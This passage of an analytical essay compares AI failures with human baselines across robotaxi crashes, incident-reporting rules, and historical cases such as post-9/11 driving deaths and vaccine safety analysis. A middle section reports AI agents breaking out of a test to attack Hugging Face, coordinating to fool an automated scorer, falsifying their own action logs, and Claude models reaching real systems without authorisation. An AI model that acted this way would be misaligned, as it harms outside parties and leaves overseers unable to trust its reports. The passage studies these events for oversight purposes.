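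The dragging was much more informative. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was supposed to clear the lane. Every Cruise car with that software could have made the same mistake, and the company recalled all 950 of them. Human drivers sometimes drag people too, usually while fleeing the scene, but an attentive driver who has just hit someone in front of her car knows not to drive forward. Cruise estimated that without a software update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, that rate would mean about three to 27 such crashes. The dragging therefore justified taking the cars off the road until Cruise had corrected the software.

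Cruise's reports to regulators were a separate, human failure. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for a crash a human had started. Cruise employees tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor connection interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

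Cruise's failure to report the dragging fully is the best justification for the suspension. Regulators depend on a company for its mileage and for most of what they know about its minor crashes. Once a company has left the worst part of a crash out of a report, they have to ask what else is missing, and they can put much less trust in its good statistics. If Cruise had described the dragging fully the next morning, an order to disable the pull-over manoeuvre might have been enough. Cruise's leaders were right that a human had caused the first impact, but their focus on that point drew attention away from the dragging, which did reflect on their software.

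None of this is strong evidence against Waymo, which had different software and managers, but it did give regulators a reason to ask Waymo what its own cars do after a collision.

### What the stalled cars revealed

By contrast, the failure of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 was informative even though no one was hurt. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that these requests overwhelmed its ability to respond during the blackout. Slotkin adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and describes their stops as a failsafe.

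We can't infer much about crash risk from the 7,000 crossings or the lack of crashes. If each crossing covered a tenth of a mile, the total is 700 miles. Human drivers in the San Francisco area have 2.4 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Even if such crashes were 100 times as frequent at dark junctions, human drivers would cover 700 miles without one about 85 per cent of the time. To judge how often the cars failed, we would need to know how many stalled, for how long, and how many of the 7,000 crossings needed help.

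The stalled cars revealed a weakness that gets worse as a fleet grows. Suppose each car needs help once every 20 minutes in a blackout, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep 400 cars moving, so a test with 400 cars would find nothing wrong. With 800 cars, requests pile up until about half the fleet is waiting, and with 1,600, about three-quarters is. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen in any system where many machines need help from the same few people at once. Human drivers don't have this problem because each decides for herself what to do at a junction.

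A stalled car can also do harm without a collision. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had called the company's chief executive to have the cars removed. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening. Tow truck operators told Axios they had spent hours removing cars. The blackout also forced San Francisco's rail services to cut back.

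The evidence therefore supported demands for more remote staff, fewer requests for confirmation, and a direct line between the city and the company, but not the conclusion that the cars were more likely than people to hit someone in the dark. Waymo began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, and eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that the company also revised its emergency plans while a state regulator reviewed the incident.

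### Would a human have hit the child harder?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Police said the child was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that the child had minor ones.

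Defant reports that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model of human reactions, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. This is the right kind of comparison, and a rough calculation suggests that Waymo's estimate is plausible. If the car and the modelled driver both slow by 8 metres per second every second, braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes about 3.2 metres, and braking from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2. The driver would therefore have started braking two metres later, a delay of about a quarter of a second at 17 miles per hour. A machine could easily react that much faster than a person.

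But the comparison appears to assume that the human was also driving at 17 miles per hour. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars outside a school might have slowed down before any child ran out. If she had been driving at 12 miles per hour, with the same distance and quarter-second delay, she would have hit the child at about 2 miles per hour, more slowly than the Waymo did. The model shows that the car reacted well to an emergency, but not that it had been careful enough beforehand. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiments made a similar distinction, expecting machines to react quickly and humans to anticipate danger.

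NHTSA's notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into this earlier stage, including whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The investigation also covers how Waymo's system is designed to behave in school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The notice contains no findings on these points, so it neither confirms nor refutes Waymo's claim.

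Waymo said the car had performed exactly as planned, according to Axios. If 17 miles per hour was too fast for that street, the same plan would make other cars too fast on similar streets, and NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles use this version of the driving system. One collision with minor injuries barely changes the estimate of how often Waymo's cars hurt pedestrians, but it can expose a design choice that every car repeats on school mornings. Regulators can check that choice from speed records without waiting for another child to be hit.

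### AI agents and the missing human baseline

Each of these driving cases can be compared with what a person would have done. That comparison is often impossible for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have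 done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, so that they could fool it.

Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but human investigators read the same records.

Net harm is impossible to calculate because there is no human baseline for any of this. Security testers sometimes exceed their instructions, and someone could in principle count how often. But no one has ever given the same exam to tens of thousands of people in separate rooms and found 700 of them attacking an outside company together.

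It is also unclear how to count the incident. Counting it as 700 failures would overstate how often agents behave this way, because the agents influenced one another and most joined an effort already under way. A count of one is closer to the truth for estimating frequency. But the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so their number matters a great deal when judging severity.

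The test's conditions limit what it can show about agents in ordinary use. The agents were supposed to hack, and many of those that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. An agent that books flights faces neither condition. METR also acknowledges that its data missed some of the activity and that its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, the incident proved that large-scale cooperation of this kind is possible, which a sceptic could reasonably have called speculation before July.

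Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) assuming from early public accounts that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. In this case, early publicity made a failure look much milder than it was. Cotra also writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to AI systems taking control. That is a personal impression, since no one can measure such a distance. Cotra's more concrete argument is that agents that cared about deceiving human investigators, instead of a scorer, could have hidden their tracks better.

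Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling such agents "rogue" makes them sound human and obscures what went wrong. The objection matters for the remedy, because if the agents were simply pursuing a high score by any means available, better isolation and scoring would remove much of the danger. But it does not make the incident less informative, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever we call the agents' motives.

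A similar dispute arose over Anthropic, whose Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of this error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. If the error fully explains the incidents, correcting it should end the problem, but if the models' goals contributed, similar behaviour could appear wherever the models have the opportunity.

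Only an investigation of causes can separate the two. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The researchers could also search the training data for similar incidents, or remove parts of it to see whether the behaviour changes. Such experiments can produce many observations from a single failure.

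### Why everyday success says little about catastrophe

An AI system that prevents thousands of small mistakes may be well worth using, but those successes are poor evidence about whether it could cause a catastrophe. A chatbot that corrects a million tax returns has had a million chances to make an arithmetic error but perhaps none to seize control of a computer network.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same three, a fourth that the company already knew about, and no others as serious. That is about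 one in 120 million, which makes Claude seem about 2,500 times safer. But most of the additional transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so the first rate is more useful for judging what Claude does when it has the opportunity.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, as the first section's example of a rare but widespread fault showed. The evidence is even weaker for AI models because companies release new ones every few months.

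METR's review of Anthropic's safety shows how a finding of low risk today can fail to reassure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was probably right for the models of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They did not think that Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, or that its methods would reliably detect a higher risk. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

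It matters why the risk is low, because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and an attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The risk is one in 10,000. If a new model is just as likely to try but succeeds one time in ten, the risk rises to one in 100, though the model's everyday work may have improved.

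Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in skills that AI companies need for their own research, and say that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One argument in Anthropic's report relies on experience with earlier models, and the report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

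### When a clean record misleads

A record without failures is stronger evidence of safety when someone would probably have noticed a failure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous flaw that will show itself once a year. A year without an alarm lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if monitoring would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to about 18 per cent if monitoring would catch it one time in ten.

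Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing material for METR. Anyone who judged the models by their known incidents that spring would have seen a clean record, even though the incident had already happened. The later search is more reassuring because it was much wider, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged.

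Companies may also know of failures they have not made public. Moody writes that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on tasks together. Some of the agents posed as one of the site's administrators. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before it became public.

Companies publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. These problems make good scores hard to interpret, whereas a visible failure at least shows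 that a test could find something.

A clean record should still lower our estimate of the risk, but only by as much as the quality of the monitoring allows. If a clean record counted as evidence of danger, as a failure does, no result could count in a system's favour.

### Four questions to ask about a failure

The cases suggest four questions that regulators, reporters and ordinary readers can ask about a failure before they know any rates: whether it has a new cause, whether other copies of the system share that cause, whether harm per exposure will rise as use grows, and whether the system or its maker hid anything.

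| Failure | New cause? | Shared across copies? | Worse with scale? | Concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more ordinary robotaxi crash | No | Usually unclear | No | No |
| Cruise, first impact | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Cruise, dragging | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the company |
| Waymo, San Francisco blackout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | No | Yes, if 17 mph was too fast | No | No sign of it |
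| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, by some agents |

A failure with no "yes" in its row should be counted in the crash statistics, and a regulator should wait for the rate before doing anything more. A new cause is a reason to look for earlier near misses that no one recognised at the time. If other copies share the fault, the company should restrict the behaviour in all of them until it has a fix that works. That can take several attempts, as it did with the school buses. A fault that gets worse with scale is a reason to limit growth, even if today's harm is small. San Francisco could have let the existing robotaxis return the next day, as they did, but required enough remote staff before the fleet could grow.

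Concealment calls for a different response, because it casts doubt on the evidence behind the other answers. A regulator who discovers concealment needs records that neither the company nor the AI system could have altered. Until she has them, she should give less weight to the reported past successes as well as to the account of the failure.

The test helps decide what to investigate, but no one has measured how well it works. People could also answer yes too readily, since almost any software fault is shared to some extent and a frightening failure tends to feel new. Writing down the suspected cause, and what would show it to be wrong, makes it harder to answer yes too readily. In Santa Monica, for example, the suspicion that Waymo's cars drive too fast past schools would be wrong if speed records showed that they slow down at least as much as careful human drivers on the same streets.

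## What happens when regulators count only AI harm

A regulator who waits for a rate of harm, such as a crash rate, before acting needs somebody to collect it, and nobody does for most AI systems. The main American and European rules on AI incidents require companies to report harm involving their systems. Few of these rules also require companies to report how much people used the systems, and none requires them to report how much harm people would have caused doing the same work.

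### Crash reports without miles

An IIHS study comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers used reports that companies file under a 2021 NHTSA order. The order covers automated driving systems, including prototypes with a human on board, and driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise constantly.

Companies originally had to report every crash of an automated driving system. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed that duty from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing. Crashes that only damaged property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, a company must report only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so it no longer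 has to report another driver gently bumping a stationary robotaxi.

The higher threshold brings the reports a little closer to what a person would report to the police, but it also means that counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable. A drop in reports could be due to safer vehicles or just to the new threshold.

The amendment did not add mileage to the data companies must report, and in May 2026 the agency rejected requests to include it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects that was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons of technologies. The agency can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating. It also declined to collect data on near misses or successful interventions by the software, because doing so would create extra work for companies.

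This defence has some merit. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. An investigator looking for a software fault needs a good account of the crash but doesn't need to know how many miles were driven without incident.

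The argument about extra work is weaker, at least for mileage. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that complying with the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report on automated driving systems also reported its mileage every month, and each report took two hours, as a crash report does, the total would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8 per cent. At the agency's estimate of labour costs, that is roughly $200,000 a year for the industry, though checking the figures would add to that.

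The lack of mileage in federal crash data will matter more as fleets grow. From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes of automated driving systems, a pace of about 950 a year. NHTSA's paperwork estimate allows for 5,425 a year. If the count rises nearly sixfold, the increase will look dramatic in the news, but the federal data will not show whether the vehicles became more dangerous or drove six times as far.

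Companies still have much stronger reasons to report a crash than human drivers do. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to filter out trivial crashes.

Waymo was the only operator in the IIHS study to volunteer its driverless mileage. Vehicles from Cruise, Zoox and other companies were involved in 70 of the 159 police-reportable crashes, but outsiders cannot compare those vehicles with human drivers without knowing how many driverless miles they traveled.

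California has gone further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026, and a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the update the most significant since 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the exact duties depend on the type of permit. The state can use the mileage to calculate each operator's crash rate, but it still needs the crash rate for human drivers on the same streets as a comparison. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, which gives it options short of a full suspension like the one it imposed on Cruise.

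Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. According to the White House budget office's federal rulemaking agenda, one planned rule will identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". NHTSA is also drafting a rule to make crash reporting permanent, since the current order expires in April 2028. Either rule could require companies to report miles driven, but the agency has not committed to that.

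### Reporting rules for other AI systems

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to national regulators. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident is broadly one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that no one has to combine the reports or publish them.

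Article 72 comes closest to requiring exposure data, because it obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform in use. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it doesn't prescribe a method of analysis. One company could count complaints while another measured errors per thousand decisions, and a regulator could not compare the results.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, Article 73 would have produced only four months of reports by December 2026.

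American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and covers events such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Neither law requires the state to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

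| Rule | What companies report | Exposure | Human baseline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Crashes | Not required | Not required | In force |
| California DMV rules | Collisions, failures, stuck vehicles | Miles, depending on permit | Not required | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Not required | Not required | In force |
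| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Serious incidents and monitoring of high-risk systems | Left to the company | Not required | Planned for August 2026, delay proposed |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Not required | Not required | In force |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | Not required | Not required | Starts in 2027 |

The lack of a human baseline matters more in some cases than in others. SB 53 deals with events that have no human equivalent, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so a regulator loses nothing by counting AI harm without a human comparison. The comparison matters for driving and screening job applicants because people did this work before AI and hurt others while doing it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but the full system is not due to start until 2027.

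### The road deaths after September 2001

A regulator who counts only the harm AI causes may restrict a system that prevents more harm than it causes. No one appears to have measured how much harm such a mistake does with AI, so the best evidence comes from other technologies that people gave up after a disaster.

Many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that there were about 350 extra road deaths, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the period to a year and estimated 1,500 extra deaths. Fatal crashes exceeded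 the earlier average in every month, and traffic on interstate highways rose.

An average of earlier years is a crude baseline because it ignores trends and weather. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) adjusted for both and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. Over the same three months, the monthly rate adds up to nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate.

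Researchers also disagree about what caused the rise in deaths. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that the rise was concentrated in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations involving alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* that deaths had risen most in states where driving had risen most. Closeness to New York explained some of the extra driving, but the availability of roads and cars explained more.

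People don't always switch to the more dangerous option. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards made fewer train trips, but Alejandro López-Rousseau (2005) found no rise in driving or road deaths.

The American case shows that fear of a safer technology can kill people, though its toll is uncertain. The lesson also applies fairly well to robotaxis, because the alternative is again a human driver. At the rates in the IIHS study, moving ten million miles from Waymo's cars to human drivers would cause about 28 extra police-reportable crashes. If passengers cancelled half of those journeys or went by train, there would be seven or eight extra crashes. The comparison is much harder for a chatbot that answers medical questions. Without it, some people would see a doctor, some would search the web and others would do nothing, and nobody knows how much harm each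 choice would cause.

### Germany's nuclear reactors

The second case is Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and scheduled the rest for closure. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open, then estimated how the difference between predicted and actual generation affected air pollution and health.

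Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 version of their paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the published version, they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from these deaths. They conclude that a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

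The 1,100 deaths are an estimate made by applying general research on pollution and mortality to the extra emissions, so nobody can name the people who died. The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the policy. Germany had already planned in 2002 to phase out nuclear power over about two decades, and had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so many of them might have closed anyway. A defender of the policy can also argue that closing the reactors strengthened public support for wind and solar power. If so, keeping them open would have saved fewer lives than the model implies.

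The German decision resembles banning one company's robotaxis because another company's crashed. But unlike with most decisions about AI, researchers had good data on both options, because nuclear and coal plants had been running for decades. The study is a poor argument against caution with the most powerful AI models, because there is no comparable record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe or the harm from going without them.

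### RAND's forecast of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to estimate in advance the harm that excessive caution about self-driving cars would cause. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of sets of assumptions about how quickly the technology would improve and spread.

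In RAND's model, waiting never saved a substantial number of lives in the long run, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Most of these deaths come in later decades, because the model assumes that cars improve faster once many of them are on public roads, so a country that starts early has safer cars sooner. The benefit is small at first. If 40,000 people died on the roads each year and cars that were 10 per cent safer did 5 per cent of the driving, those cars would prevent 200 deaths a year.

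That assumption is the main weakness of the forecast. Companies can also learn from simulations and supervised test drives, which would make waiting less harmful. The forecast also depends on the first cars being 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Confirming this could take billions of miles of driving, so a regulator following the more permissive policy might admit cars that were no safer. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that the prospect of saving lives later does not justify putting road users at extra risk now.

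A public backlash could also reverse the result. Suppose self-driving cars would eventually do half of all driving and be 90 per cent safer than people, preventing 18,000 deaths a year. If a backlash against early crashes delayed that point by one year, the loss would equal 90 years of the early benefit of 200 deaths prevented a year.

The study is best read as a forecast from 2017, when many people expected self-driving cars to be widespread within a few years. Adoption has been much slower. Slotkin argues that the double standard for machines already causes deaths by slowing adoption. That is plausible, but the price of the vehicles and the work of preparing each new city also slow adoption, and no one has separated these effects from the effect of public fear.

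### Good results from missing miles

Missing exposure data can also make a system look safer than it is, as happened when NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot. The agency closed the investigation in January 2017 and reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 per cent after they received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla cited the figure in its defence after the fatal crash in California in March 2018.

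A small research company, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and published its analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). Many cars had gaps in their mileage records from before they received Autosteer. NHTSA's calculation in effect treated the missing miles as zero but still counted crashes from that period, so the crash rate before Autosteer came out too high.

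In a hypothetical example, a fleet has ten crashes in ten million miles both before and after an update, so its crash rate stays at 1.00 per million miles. If the records omit four million of the earlier miles, the rate before the update appears to be 1.67, and the update appears to have reduced the crash rate by 40 per cent.

Only 5,714 of the roughly 44,000 Teslas had complete mileage data, and the crash rate for those cars rose by 59 per cent after they received Autosteer. The regulator's reassuring figure therefore had little support. The increase does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because the cars with complete records may have been unusual and the data did not show whether drivers were using the system when they crashed.

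Companies can also choose a comparison that flatters them. Tesla has for years published the distance its cars travel per crash with Autopilot on and off. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile with or without it. In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, Noah Goodall (2023) found that adjusting for road type removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, and that also adjusting for drivers' ages removed the rest. Tesla did not publish these details, so Goodall had to estimate them from outside sources. Both Tesla examples concern driver assistance, but the same choices could make a driverless fleet look safer too.

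When disclosure is voluntary, the company with the best record has the most reason to disclose, and people may then take its results as typical of the industry. Suppose one operator has 64 crashes in 50 million miles and a second has 12 in two million. Together they have 1.46 crashes per million miles, 64 per cent fewer than the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. But the second operator has six per million, about 50 per cent more than people. A legislator who hears only that "driverless cars crash 64 per cent less" could vote to allow both on the road. Slotkin's case for faster adoption relies on Waymo's figures, though the essay also notes that autonomous vehicles are not all the same. There is no direct evidence that a regulator has approved a dangerous fleet because of Waymo's record, but the federal data would not prevent it.

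### Harm outside the definitions

A reporting rule also determines what the regulator is not told. NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo had no duty under the order to report that its cars had driven past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The agency says it also relies on complaints from vehicle owners and on media reports to decide what to investigate. For faults that have not yet caused a crash, the regulator therefore depends partly on the same selection of news stories that misleads the public.

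Slow harms, such as a credit model's unfair refusals, are even less likely to reach a regulator, because no single refusal looks like a serious incident. Agarwal and Nene (2025) observe in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that reporting to public databases is voluntary and brings no reward, so these databases do little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating sparse or missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

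Human loan officers also turned people down unfairly, and those refusals were rarely recorded as incidents either, so the missing harm does not show that the credit model is worse than what it replaced. If a lender files no incident reports for a year, the regulator still does not know whether applicants are treated better or worse than before.

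## How an oversight body can count harm against a human baseline

An oversight body could fill these gaps with counterfactual harm accounting. It would regularly publish the harm an AI system causes next to the harm people would have caused doing the same work, and state the exposure and uncertainty. Health authorities already make a similar comparison for vaccines, because in any large vaccination campaign some people fall ill soon after the injection for unrelated reasons.

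### How vaccine regulators allow for coincidence

In 2006, four people in Israel died within 24 hours of a flu vaccination. The deaths made news around the world and interrupted the vaccination campaign. *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) reports that all four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. More than one in 1,000 such patients died every week, so about 20 deaths within a day of vaccination would have been expected by chance.

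Black and colleagues wrote as many countries were starting to vaccinate against swine flu, and they wanted officials to calculate such numbers in advance:

expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate × risk window

The background rate is how often an illness occurs without the vaccine. The risk window is the period after the injection in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, affects one or two Americans per million each month. If 100 million Americans each had one dose of a harmless vaccine, doctors would still see 200 or more cases over the next six weeks.

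Observed-to-expected analysis divides the number of reported cases by the expected number. For 10 million people vaccinated in the UK, Black and colleagues expected 21.5 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks. If doctors reported 40, the ratio would be 1.86, but chance affects the count. *Safety evaluation of the single-dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine among healthcare workers*, a South African study, accounts for this by calculating a 95 per cent interval for the observed count and dividing both ends by the expected number. In this example, the resulting interval for the ratio is 1.33 to 2.53. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, a German study, treats an interval entirely above 1 as a signal that needs further investigation.

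If doctors report only 12 cases, the ratio is 0.56, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.97. A ratio this low more likely means that doctors failed to report some cases than that the vaccine prevents the syndrome. If they reported half of the cases, the true ratio is about 1.1.

The same calculation works for AI, where the expected harm is exposure multiplied by the human baseline. But while a system safer than humans should have a ratio of observed to expected harm below 1, missing reports also lower that ratio, so unreported harm is easy to mistake for safety. An oversight body for AI therefore has to worry about missing reports even more than a vaccine regulator does.

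### What the method missed during the pandemic

Observed-to-expected analysis is better at measuring a suspected problem than at discovering one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Medicines Agency told vaccine makers to use it to look for new side effects. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method uncovered no new safety problem. Traditional methods, mainly reports of individual cases, revealed the real ones. Most of the paper's authors work for companies that had to do the calculations, so they have an interest in doing fewer, but they also cite the minutes of the agency's safety committee.

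Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was on the companies' lists from the start, and the first analyses showed no excess. The problem came to light when Israel's health ministry noticed cases in young men who had recently had the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. When researchers split the results by age and sex, they found clearly more cases than expected in younger people, particularly males, after the second dose.

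A poor baseline can also produce false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that, in some scenarios, comparisons with unadjusted background rates wrongly flagged up to 100 per cent of pairs in which the vaccine did not cause the illness. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring background rates around a doctor's visit, reduced the error rate to around 50 per cent.

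### Defining the harm and the exposure

An oversight body should start by writing down what it will count. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For a city's robotaxis, the question might be, "Among driverless taxis, per million miles driven on the city's streets, how many crashes injure someone per calendar year?"

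To compare driverless taxis with human drivers, an oversight body must ask questions that make sense for both. It can ask how often each has crashes with injuries, but not how often each sends requests to remote staff, because human drivers have no remote staff. The body can still track these requests, as long as it leaves them out of net harm.

The oversight body also has to count incidents rather than filings. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, started with 3,773 federal filings on automated driving systems and had 2,450 incidents left after removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which the system was not driving.

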